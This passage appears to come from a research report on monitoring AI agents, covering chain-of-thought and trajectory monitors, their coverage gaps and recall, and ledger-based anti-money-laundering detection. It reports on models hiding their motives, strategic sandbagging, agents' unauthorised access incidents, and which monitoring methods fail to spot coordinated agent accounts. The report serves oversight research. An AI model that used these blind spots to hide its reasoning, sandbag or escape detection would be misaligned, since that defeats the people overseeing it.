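The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Anthropic researchers have found that models can use information without mentioning it, so an agent might also leave out its motives.

Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor doesn't need the complete reasoning, only enough of it to reveal the behaviour in question. An agent that multiplies large numbers may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. One of Anthropic's results supports this. Its output monitor, given only the reasoning, still flagged 97% of a set of SHADE-Arena runs after Anthropic had removed direct discussion of the side goal, so the steps an agent plans may reveal a goal it never states.

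Some evidence also suggests that current models are bad at deliberately hiding their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this weakness as reassuring for safety, though OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review. Developers can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence by penalising what a model writes there, so OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on it.

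A model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, or because it could not do the task otherwise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the first propensity and the second necessity. Necessity is much better protection, because an agent that has to write in order to plan a complicated theft will leave the plan behind even if it would otherwise conceal it, whereas a tendency could change with the next round of training. According to the paper, existing evaluations didn't separate the two and mostly used simple question answering, which is a poor guide to long and harmful projects. The paper also warns about models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words, which would give a monitor much less to read even if nobody had trained them to hide anything.

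Sandbagging is hard to catch for a related reason. An agent that does a safety experiment slightly worse than it could doesn't have to take any suspicious action. Anthropic estimates that its monitors would catch most kinds of misaligned behaviour by a coding agent, but it makes an exception for strategic sandbagging. Ledger monitoring can't catch this kind of sandbagging either, because it leaves nothing in a bank's records.

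### Who can read the trajectory

An AI company that uses its own agents has their trajectories and wants to find any misalignment. But it still has to monitor all of its agents, and outside checks have found gaps.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes sending outside evaluators into AI companies, cites a pilot by METR at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from its coding agent, Claude Code, and missed all calls made by subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents.

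OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its traffic escaped monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR later estimated that the monitoring could reach only 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Unless the two figures cover different traffic, OpenAI's was far too low. If harmful runs are spread evenly across traffic, a monitor that covers 75% of traffic and catches 90% of the harmful runs in it catches about 68% of all harmful runs.

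Openly downloadable models are a harder problem, because a fraudster who runs one has the only copy of its trajectory, and better monitors don't change that. Monitoring can still cover some of the most capable agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on their own servers and can read the trajectories. That coverage matters less as downloadable models improve, and it doesn't help with harm that needs only a modest model, such as opening hundreds of false accounts.

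### The cost of reading

Monitoring with a language model means paying for one model to read what another has written, and the amount it reads can grow much faster than the run. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the monitor rereads the whole history at every step, it reads 55,000 tokens for a run of 10 steps and about 5 million for a run of 100. Sampling and saving earlier work for reuse both reduce the cost, but they make the system more complicated or less thorough.

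Anthropic's search for its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' computers gives an idea of how many transcripts may need checking. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and the model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it selected, just under 2%. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and storing them costs money.

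Long runs can also make monitors less accurate. On a set of 20 difficult transcripts, Anthropic's current full-exchange monitor had a recall of 87%. Recall fell to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each transcript, and to 32% when it added another 200,000 after it. The last condition is harsher than normal use, where the monitor reads a transcript many times as it grows. On a broader internal set, recall stayed at 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens in front. Runs can also be too long for a monitor to read at all, as 23% of METR's were for its weakest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Including the agents' reasoning made this worse by lengthening the transcripts. METR plans to divide long transcripts into pieces.

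Human attention is even scarcer. If each of Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews took half an hour, they would take 25 hours, most of one researcher's working week. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful runs but would also send more harmless ones to the same person. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes recording more detail and flagging more doubtful events only for selected high-risk runs. This is sensible if the developer can tell beforehand which runs are risky. Anthropic's first search, which was quick but too narrow, suggests that this judgement can easily be wrong.

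### Whether outsiders can check the monitors

A bank or regulator that can't read the trajectories has to rely on what developers publish about their monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the published information isn't enough to judge how well the monitors work. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take.

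According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this may show only that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but GovAI objects that a later filter may discard those flags before a person sees them. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes one small test of such a filter. Staff put five attack transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter kept four. Five transcripts are too few for a useful estimate. Anthropic also did no such test of the filter behind its output monitor, whose rules it changes regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

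GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, and companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection. An outsider could multiply the first three figures to estimate the share of harmful runs the whole system catches. If a company monitored 90% of its output, 80% of attacks in that output reached a person and reviewers escalated 90% of those, the company would act on only about 65% of attacks, even though each individual figure is at least 80%.

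METR has gone further and disputed how much a company can conclude from its own evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public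 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If they are right, a flagged trajectory can still be strong evidence against a particular run, but a lack of flags is much weaker evidence that the other runs are safe. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new test of its monitors, so their doubts are about the company's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and made no redactions.

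## How ledger monitors find suspicious accounts

A bank can't read an agent's trajectory and has no good way to check the developer's monitors, but it can examine its own records. It has to use names, amounts and dates to pick out the few accounts that deserve a closer look. Some banks use little more than fixed rules. Others compare each account with normal behaviour or map the links between accounts. These methods only produce alerts, and people decide what to do about them.

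### From customer profile to report

Suppose a small web-design firm opens a bank account and says it expects about $5,000 a month from local clients, which the bank records in the firm's profile. In the fourth month, $40,000 arrives from a dozen strangers and leaves within a day. The bank's software raises an alert because the payments break a rule or push the account's risk score above a threshold. An analyst compares the payments with the profile and may ask the firm to explain them. If the explanation is poor, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects and studies such reports. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

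FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that American bank examiners use, lists five components of monitoring and reporting suspicious activity: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and monitoring the customer afterwards. Alerts can come from software, a cashier who notices something odd, or police asking about a customer. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. Once the transactions add up to $5,000, it must file a report if it has reason to suspect laundering, or if the transactions make no sense for that customer and it knows of no reasonable explanation. It may report smaller sums voluntarily. According to the manual, no bank can detect every illicit transaction, so examiners focus on whether the bank's process is sound.

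In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes more by results than by procedure. The proposal would keep the programmes' essential structure, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Researchers are also testing language models on the analyst's part of the work. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests them mainly on SynthAML, an artificial data set of more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, modelled on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord.

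### Fixed rules and normal behaviour

A fixed rule flags any payment or group of payments that meets a stated condition. FFIEC gives several examples for cash: a transaction above $10,000, one between $7,000 and $10,000, or repeated transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. American banks already have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so the lower limits are meant to catch customers who stay just below that figure. More elaborate systems combine rules, such as one for all retail customers and a stricter one for a riskier group.

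An analyst can see immediately why a rule raised an alert, and rules work even on a customer who joined yesterday. But a rule catches only behavior that someone has anticipated. The cash rules would do little against agents, because agents don't handle cash. A bank would have to write new rules, such as an alert for any account that pays more than ten new companies in a day, before knowing how often honest agents do that.

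Instead of setting one limit for everybody, a bank can compare an account with its own past or with similar accounts. FFIEC calls systems that do this "intelligent", a generous word for what can be simple arithmetic. A basic score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is this month's figure, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. Suppose an account normally spends $500 a month, with a standard deviation of $100, and this month it spends $900. Its score is (900 − 500) / 100 = 4, a large departure from its past. Similar businesses spend $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $400, so its score against them is (900 − 1,000) / 400 = −0.25, which is quite ordinary. The business may simply have grown.

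An account can also look normal against its own history but unusual among its peers. FFIEC warns against relying on an account's history alone and gives the example of a check-cashing business, which should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers. If it has always deposited large sums of cash instead, it will stand out only when compared with other check-cashing businesses.

The bank still has to choose a threshold. If spending followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of accounts would score above 3 by chance each month, or 1,350 in a bank with a million accounts. Real spending has more extreme months than a bell curve predicts, because people buy cars and firms pay annual bills, so the bank would probably get more false alerts. Both comparisons are also harder to make for agents. An account opened last week has little history, and an agent that books travel one day and rents servers the next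 has no settled peer group.

### Patterns in the account graph

With rules and baselines, a bank usually judges accounts one at a time. An account graph is a network whose nodes are accounts and links are payments or shared details, such as a card, device or address. Some forms of laundering have a recognisable shape in this graph. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) defines eight such shapes, including the four below.

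| Shape | Definition | Innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays at least two others | An employer paying wages |
| Fan-in | At least two accounts pay the same one | Customers paying a shop |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several others, which all pay the same final account | Employees who rent from the same landlord |
| Simple cycle | Money returns to the account it started from, passing through each other account only once | Firms that buy from one another |

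In a laundering scheme, one person or group controls all the accounts, but the graph doesn't show who controls them. Many innocent payments form the same shapes, so a monitor has to combine the shape with details such as timing and amounts.

Software can count how many cycles or scatter-gather structures each payment belongs to and record these counts alongside the payment's amount, date and currency. A conventional model, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), then learns from labelled cases which combinations are suspicious. In *BlazingAML* (2026), adding such counts improved detection on every data set.

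With a graph neural network, nobody has to choose the shapes beforehand. The network gives each account a list of numbers, which at first are just facts such as its age or spending, and updates the list in rounds. In each round, the account receives a message from every neighbour, and the network combines the messages with the account's own numbers. With small changes of notation, and using a sum to combine the messages, Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption*, write the update as

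h(v, l) = φ( h(v, l − 1), Σ ψ( h(u, l − 1) ) )

Here h(v, l) is the list for account v after round l, and the sum Σ runs over all neighbours u of v. The function ψ turns a neighbour's list into a message, and φ combines the sum of these messages with the account's old list. Training on labelled cases sets both functions.

For example, suppose account F funds accounts A and B, which have never paid each other. Each account starts with one number, its monthly spending on cloud computing, which is $400 for A, $400 for B and $0 for F. ψ passes each number on unchanged, and φ adds the total an account receives to its old number. After the first round F has 800, and after the second A has 400 + 800 = 1,200. If F funded only A, A would end with 800, so A's number after two rounds depends on what B spends.

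This works only if messages also travel from payee to payer. F pays A and B, so if messages travelled only in the direction of payment, F would receive nothing from either of them. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) adds messages in the reverse direction and ways of handling repeated payments between the same two accounts. It proves that a sufficiently powerful network with these changes can identify any directed pattern.

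The direction of the messages also matters in practice. Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are high. When Bilgi and colleagues let messages travel only in the direction of the payments, their network's F1 on an artificial data set fell from 64% to 43%. It fell to 58% when messages could travel only in the opposite direction.

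### What a payment system can add

A bank can draw only the part of the graph that its own customers touch. The operator of a payment system has records of every transfer it carries between banks but knows little about the people who make them. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England, measured how much the operator's data would add to what banks already have. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an institution owned by central banks.)

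The project team had no suitable real data with reliable labels, so it generated 308 million payments over one year among 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. It planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, including fan-in, fan-out and cycles. In the training data, 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. Each bank had full data on its own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and code numbers for the sender and receiver.

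The team trained its models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three months. It withheld the labels for the other three types from training to see whether the models could find unfamiliar schemes. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored highest, roughly enough for a perfect model to catch every illicit account.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
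|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system had far less information than the banks but did nearly as well, and the two together found about 12% more illicit accounts than the banks alone. Banks that used the payment system's scores instead of their own did worse than before. Banks did best when they fed those scores into their own models, which could learn when to rely on them. The extra data helped most with schemes spread over many accounts at several banks, and for some of these it doubled detection accuracy.

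An operator can also choose to flag very few accounts. When the payment system flagged only its 500 highest-scoring accounts, 95% of the flags were correct. To find 51% of the illicit accounts, it had to flag so many that only 27% of the flags were correct.

Models that looked for anomalies without any labelled cases found 6% of illicit accounts, while the trained model found 39% on the same payment data. More than nine in ten of the anomaly models' flags were wrong. This is a problem for monitoring agents, because there are few confirmed cases of harmful agent accounts to train on. The results for new types of scheme are more encouraging, since trained models found many schemes of types that were missing from their training data. But one of the three new types was a stack, in which money passes through successive layers of accounts, and the training data already contained another type of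 stack.

The experiment also had no business accounts, so it left out most purchases of computing power. Experts designed the laundering schemes, including warning signs such as round amounts and rapid movement of funds, so a model could do well by learning how the experts expect launderers to behave. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls the improvement material but small.

### Graph methods on artificial and real payments

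Altman and colleagues built AMLworld, a simulated economy in which some characters earn money from crimes such as smuggling and then launder it. Its largest data sets contain 175 to 180 million transactions. The simulation tracks dirty money from its source, so it can correctly label every transaction as laundering or legitimate. Real data lack such labels because most laundering goes undetected. About one transaction in 800 is laundering in the data sets with more crime and one in 1,750 in the others.

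| F1 on the small AMLworld sets | More laundering | Less laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Basic graph network (2023) | 29% | 8% |
| Stronger graph network (2023) | 57% | 16% |
| Decision trees with counts of graph patterns (2023) | 63% | 27% |
| Bilgi and colleagues' graph network (2026) | 64% | 30% |

Graph networks now match decision trees that use hand-picked patterns, and some outperform them. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports a score of 78% for a more elaborate network, MEGA-PNA, on a medium-sized dataset with more laundering. But scores drop sharply when laundering is rarer. An F1 of 30% could mean that the monitor finds 30% of the laundering and 70% of its flags are wrong.

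In Altman and colleagues' tests, banks that trained a model together generally did better than banks working alone, and pooling their transactions into one graph helped even more. Privacy law makes such pooling difficult, so Bilgi and colleagues propose that a central server hold the links between pseudonymous accounts while each bank supplies its payment details in encrypted form. The server can run the detection network without decrypting those details. One query took 5.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 1.65 seconds per payment in batches, not counting communication and some of the encryption work. At the batch rate, one card could check about 52,000 payments a day, which is enough to follow up suspicious payments but not to screen every payment at a large bank. Whoever runs the server can still see which accounts pay each other.

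Results on real payments are less encouraging. The Elliptic data set, released by a company that traces cryptocurrency, covers 203,769 Bitcoin transactions, with links that follow the coins from one to the next. Investigators labelled 2% of them illicit and 21% lawful. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, trained models on the first 34 of the data set's 49 time periods and tested them on the rest. A random forest reached an F1 of 79%, against 63% for a basic graph network and 71% for an improved one. Without the features that summarised neighbouring transactions, the random forest scored 69%. The links therefore carried useful information, but the graph networks weren't the best way to use it. After a dark market closed in period 43, every method did badly, even a random forest retrained after each period.

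*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) repeated the comparison with stricter controls and ten runs per model. The random forest scored 82% and the best graph network 69%. A graph network also did better with randomly shuffled links (38%) than with the real ones (29%). Maganti argues that illicit transactions have mostly lawful neighbours, which make them look lawful too. But 29% is far below the 69% that the same kind of network reached in the main test, so the shuffling result may reflect poor training more than the value of links.

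Even the random forest's 82% may be too high, because some of Elliptic's ready-made features contain information from after the training period. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) shows how much such leaks can matter, using an extension of Elliptic that labels Bitcoin addresses, the nearest thing to accounts. Earlier work had split the addresses between training and testing without regard to date, and on that split a random forest reached an F1 of 85%. Liang and colleagues trained it only on addresses that had appeared by 18 March 2017, removed later information from those addresses' features, and tested it on addresses that appeared afterwards. Its F1 fell to 29%, about the same as for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

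Liang and colleagues ran a separate test on Elliptic in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), using graph features computed only from past links. They found that these features did poorly alone and added nothing to the original ones. The test was hard because it covered only period 42 onwards, almost entirely after the dark market had closed.

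The random forest in Liang and colleagues' strict test still did much better than chance. About 41% of its flags were correct, in a population where 5% of addresses were illicit, and it found 23% of the illicit addresses. Those figures imply that it also flagged nearly 2% of lawful addresses. If only one address in 1,000 were illicit, the same error rates would give about one correct flag in 80. This test is closer than AMLworld to the task of finding harmful agents, because many of those agents' accounts will first appear after the bank has trained its model.

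### Linking accounts at an AI company

Platforms outside banking also link accounts, and can use details that payment records lack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic believes they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation.

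The accounts in the DeepSeek operation shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same activity. One reseller's network made its accounts harder to find by mixing the copying with unrelated customers' requests. It ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place.

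Payment records would show the shared cards, but Anthropic also relied on the content of the accounts' prompts. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The case is good evidence for examining accounts together, but weaker evidence for using ledgers alone to do it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the accounts it could have found from payments, or how many honest customers its methods flagged.

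### Ten ordinary accounts

Suppose someone runs ten agents and opens an account for each at the same bank. Account F sends $600 a month to each agent's account. Each agent spends $400 of this on servers from the same cloud company and the rest on software and advertising, so together they spend $4,000 a month on servers. Assume that similar small businesses spend an average of $350 a month on servers, with a standard deviation of $100.

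| Method | Does it find them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The cash rules above | No | There is no cash, and no payment exceeds $600 |
| Comparison with the account's past | No | The accounts are new, or have always spent this much |
| Comparison with peers, one account at a time | No | (400 − 350) / 100 = 0.5 |
| Comparison with peers, all ten as one customer | Yes | (4,000 − 350) / 100 = 36.5 |
| Search for scatter-gather shapes | Finds the shape | F pays ten accounts, which all pay the cloud company |
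| Graph neural network | Possibly | It can combine the information, but needs suitable training |

Even the crudest score flags the ten accounts once the bank treats them as one customer, but the bank first has to recognize that they belong together, which is harder. A rule aimed at F could also work, such as an alert for any account that starts paying ten new accounts in a month, but it would also flag many small employers.

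A graph network can make the connection in two rounds. With the adding rule used earlier, and leaving out the cloud company, F has 4,000 after the first round and each agent's account has 4,400 after the second. An account that spends the same $400 but is its funder's only recipient ends with 800. If the network averaged the messages instead of adding them, both kinds of account would end with 800, and the network could not distinguish a funder with ten accounts from a funder with one.

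The cloud company is a much less useful link. It may have hundreds of thousands of customers, and F is unconnected with nearly all of them. Altman and colleagues' networks sampled 100 direct neighbours and 100 more two steps away, so a sample of such a company's customers would rarely include the other nine accounts. Crowded parts of a graph cause other problems too. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* cites a 2026 study in which a standard type of graph network had an F1 score of under 1% in these crowded areas.

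Even a perfect search for the shape can't show that the agents are harmful. A design agency that pays ten freelancers, all of whom rent servers from the same popular company, produces the same graph. The analyst would have to find out what F is, who opened the accounts and whether the servers run similar workloads. The bank can answer the first two questions from its customer records, but only the cloud company knows about the workloads.

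If the operator spreads the accounts over ten banks, F's bank can still see the payments fan out from F to those accounts. A company that runs a payment system could see the whole pattern, as in Project Hertha, but only if the system carries both the payments from F and the agents' payments for their servers. If the agents pay for their servers by card, a system for bank transfers carries only the payments from F.

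### What to watch in an agent's account

A monitor for agents could combine these methods with a few measurements that suit agents better than they suit people. Banks already use some of them, but there is very little evidence on how well they would identify a harmful agent.

| Feature | Who could measure it | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Spending against the task's budget | The operator, or a payment company that knows the budget | Not part of any test above |
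| Number of new payees | The bank or card issuer | No separate result in the tests above |
| New accounts | The bank or platform | A warning sign in two of Hertha's ten scheme types, with no separate result |
| Growth in balances | The bank | US banks use reports of large balance changes, but FFIEC gives no detection rate |
| Growth in computing power | The cloud company | Not part of any test above |
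| Common funding source and payee | The bank or payment system | Tested on artificial laundering schemes |
| Shared cards, internet addresses and timing | The platform | Used by Anthropic on real accounts, without published error rates |

Comparing spending with the budget is probably the most useful addition. If the operator allows $50 for a task and the agent spends $400, the bank can tell that something has gone wrong without a history or a peer group. But it needs to know the budget, which ordinary payment records don't include. An operator who wants to catch a misaligned agent has a reason to register the true figure, but a fraudster can register a budget of $10,000 to avoid being flagged.

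Growth in an account's computing power could be a sign that an agent is copying itself. An account that goes from one server to two, four and eight in successive weeks would look unusual compared with its own history long before it became one of the provider's large customers. A start-up whose product had just become popular would look unusual too. To measure how often the monitor would confuse the two, researchers could run harmless test agents that expand in this way among the provider's real customers, then count how many test agents and how many growing businesses the monitor flags.

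## What anti-money-laundering monitoring has caught

Until somebody runs such a test with agents, the anti-money-laundering system is the closest thing to a field trial of ledger monitoring. It has required American banks to keep records for investigators since 1970, and most countries now have a similar system.

The US Congress began it with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, trace how it then grew, almost always in the direction of more duties. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, as part of its campaign against drugs. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which promotes common rules and assesses how well countries follow them. The US Treasury created FinCEN a year later. After the attacks of September 11, 2001,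 Congress extended the duties to more kinds of business and told them to look for the financing of terrorism too. American firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 1.7 million in 2014. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 4.8 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). (The two counts don't match exactly. For 2022, Judge and Kashyap give 3.6 million and FinCEN 4.3 million.)

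The rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that more criminals were caught. Judge and Kashyap can't tell from the data whether it reflects more fraud, better detection, or banks filing weak reports to protect themselves.

### The share of criminal money seized

The simplest measure of success is the share of criminal money that the authorities seize. To calculate it, researchers divide the sum seized by an estimate of all the money that criminals make or launder. Governments know fairly well how much they seize, but estimating the total requires what Judge and Kashyap call "a good deal of conjecture".

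The most widely quoted figure comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which estimated that criminals may have laundered around $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world output. The authorities were seizing or freezing less than 1% of illicit flows, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). Judge and Kashyap cite UNODC's more precise figure of 0.2% for the share seized or frozen, which would be about $3.2 billion. An older International Monetary Fund estimate put laundering at 2% to 5% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion, so the same seizures could be between 0.11% and 0.27% of the total.

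Europol, the European Union's police agency, asked member states' asset recovery offices for their statistics from 2010 to 2014. Its report *Does crime still pay?* (2016) concluded that the authorities froze 2.2% of the estimated proceeds of crime and finally confiscated 1.1%. The frozen share was €2.4 billion out of €110 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. Judge and Kashyap describe the 1.1% as the share of illegal activity detected, but Europol was counting confiscations, and a bank can detect a launderer, or a court convict one, without anyone confiscating the money.

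Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) reports that law enforcement takes less than 2% of organised crime's estimated yearly proceeds. That figure is too imprecise to show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2014.

None of these figures separates out what banks' monitoring contributed. A house that police confiscate after an informer's tip would count in the same way as an account that a bank flagged.

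Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) draws the harshest conclusion from such numbers. Its subtitle asks whether this is "the world's least effective policy experiment". Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation, which is short:

$3 billion recovered a year / $3,000 billion in criminal funds a year = 0.1%

Pol adds that firms spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. His $3 billion is nearly the same as the sum UNODC's figures imply, but his rate is half as high because he estimates almost twice as much criminal money.

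Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive. But his main finding, that criminals keep nearly all their money, would hold even if his estimate were far off. If the authorities recovered ten times as much as he thinks, the rate would still be only 1%. Judging the policy from this rate is harder, because the calculation attributes the whole $3 billion to anti-money-laundering rules, which overstates their benefit, but counts recovered money as their only benefit, which understates it. Marginal Revolution concludes that governments should scrap the laws. The 0.1% can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't measure how much crime there would be without the laws.

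Judge and Kashyap agree that the low rates suggest a lot of room for improvement, but they point out that seizures can be a misleading measure of success. Suppose criminals earn $100 billion a year and the authorities seize $1 billion. Banks then improve their monitoring, and half the criminals give up, which cuts earnings to $50 billion. If the authorities still seize 1%, they take $500 million. The seizure rate hasn't changed and the amount seized has halved, even though the policy worked.

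Recovery rates are much higher when a victim has already identified the stolen money. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with its counterparts abroad to recover the proceeds of online fraud. In fiscal 2025 the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, $182.2 million, and returned $95.5 million to victims. The programme may well get the cases with the best chance of recovery, so the 50% freeze rate can't be generalised to all fraud. Still, tracing money that a victim has reported is much easier than detecting stolen money without a report, and a ledger monitor for agents would usually have to do the latter.

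### How investigators use the reports

Defenders of the system say it mainly produces information. A bank's report may help convict a fraudster who has already spent everything, but that conviction adds nothing to the seizure rate.

Investigators use the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the US Congress's audit office, surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. Between 2015 and 2018, more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports to investigate crimes. These include suspicious activity reports and the routine reports on cash. Staff most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing investigation. In FinCEN's 2025 survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

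Surveys like these don't show how often a report starts a case, since an investigator who has used a report only once in several years can answer yes. In fiscal 2025, the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, searched the reports in 94% of its cases, and almost 89% of its investigations had at least one report on the main subject, according to the IRS (2026). But only 11.7% of investigations began with a report, although the division's chief calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

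The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a report can exist without having helped anybody. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that two thirds of the investigations had a main subject with a cash report. Firms file those automatically, 21.5 million of them in fiscal 2025, and a restaurant owner under investigation for tax evasion would probably have several. Sometimes the investigation may have caused the report, since police questions about a customer can make a bank suspicious. The IRS also reports that 98% of prosecutions in cases with reports ended in conviction, but it gives no rate for similar cases without reports, so the figure doesn't show what the reports added.

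Cases that began with a report are a better measure of detection. The IRS sheet lists 1,710 investigations in fiscal 2025, and if 11.7% of those began with a report, about 200 did. Even if the full number is somewhat higher, that is very roughly one investigation for every 20,000 suspicious activity reports filed that year. FinCEN counts 464 agencies with access to its search tool, and some besides the IRS will have opened their own cases. The IRS also takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to read the reports and hand out leads. These teams seized $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, and that money is fairly directly connected to banks' reports.

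FinCEN also publishes figures for five FBI programmes.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a suspicious activity or cash report | Suspicious activity reports that included its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Organised drug crime | 47.6% | 2,173 |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 14,167 |
| Transnational organised crime and foreign terrorist organisations | 32.8% | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 27.4% | 1,990 |
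| International terrorism | 15.1% | 636 |

The last column adds up to about 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the number that firms filed that year. Some of the other 99.6% will have concerned subjects of other agencies, and some may become useful in a few years, when an investigator searches for a name. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with a connection to Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025, but again FinCEN's figures don't show how many it would have arrested without the reports.

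The reply to Pol is about half right. Bank records clearly help investigators who already have a suspect. There is much less evidence that they help identify suspects in the first place, which most proposals for monitoring agents through ledgers would need the ledgers to do.

### Deterrence and displacement

The other part of the reply is that monitoring deters crime, which would not show up in counts of arrests or seizures. In *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) found only anecdotal evidence about how the system affects laundering methods, the price of laundering and offenders' willingness to commit crimes. Price data would be especially useful because, if monitoring makes laundering riskier, launderers should charge more and the crimes behind the money should be less profitable.

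After the European Union announced its fourth anti-money-laundering directive in 2015, money-laundering networks made significantly more use of foreigners and companies, and launderers came to occupy more dominant positions in criminal groups. This looks like displacement, in which criminals change their methods and carry on, although a comparison over time can't easily rule out other causes. The rules may also have deterred some criminals, because setting up companies and recruiting people abroad takes money and effort. The evidence shows that launderers responded to the rules, but not that there was less crime.

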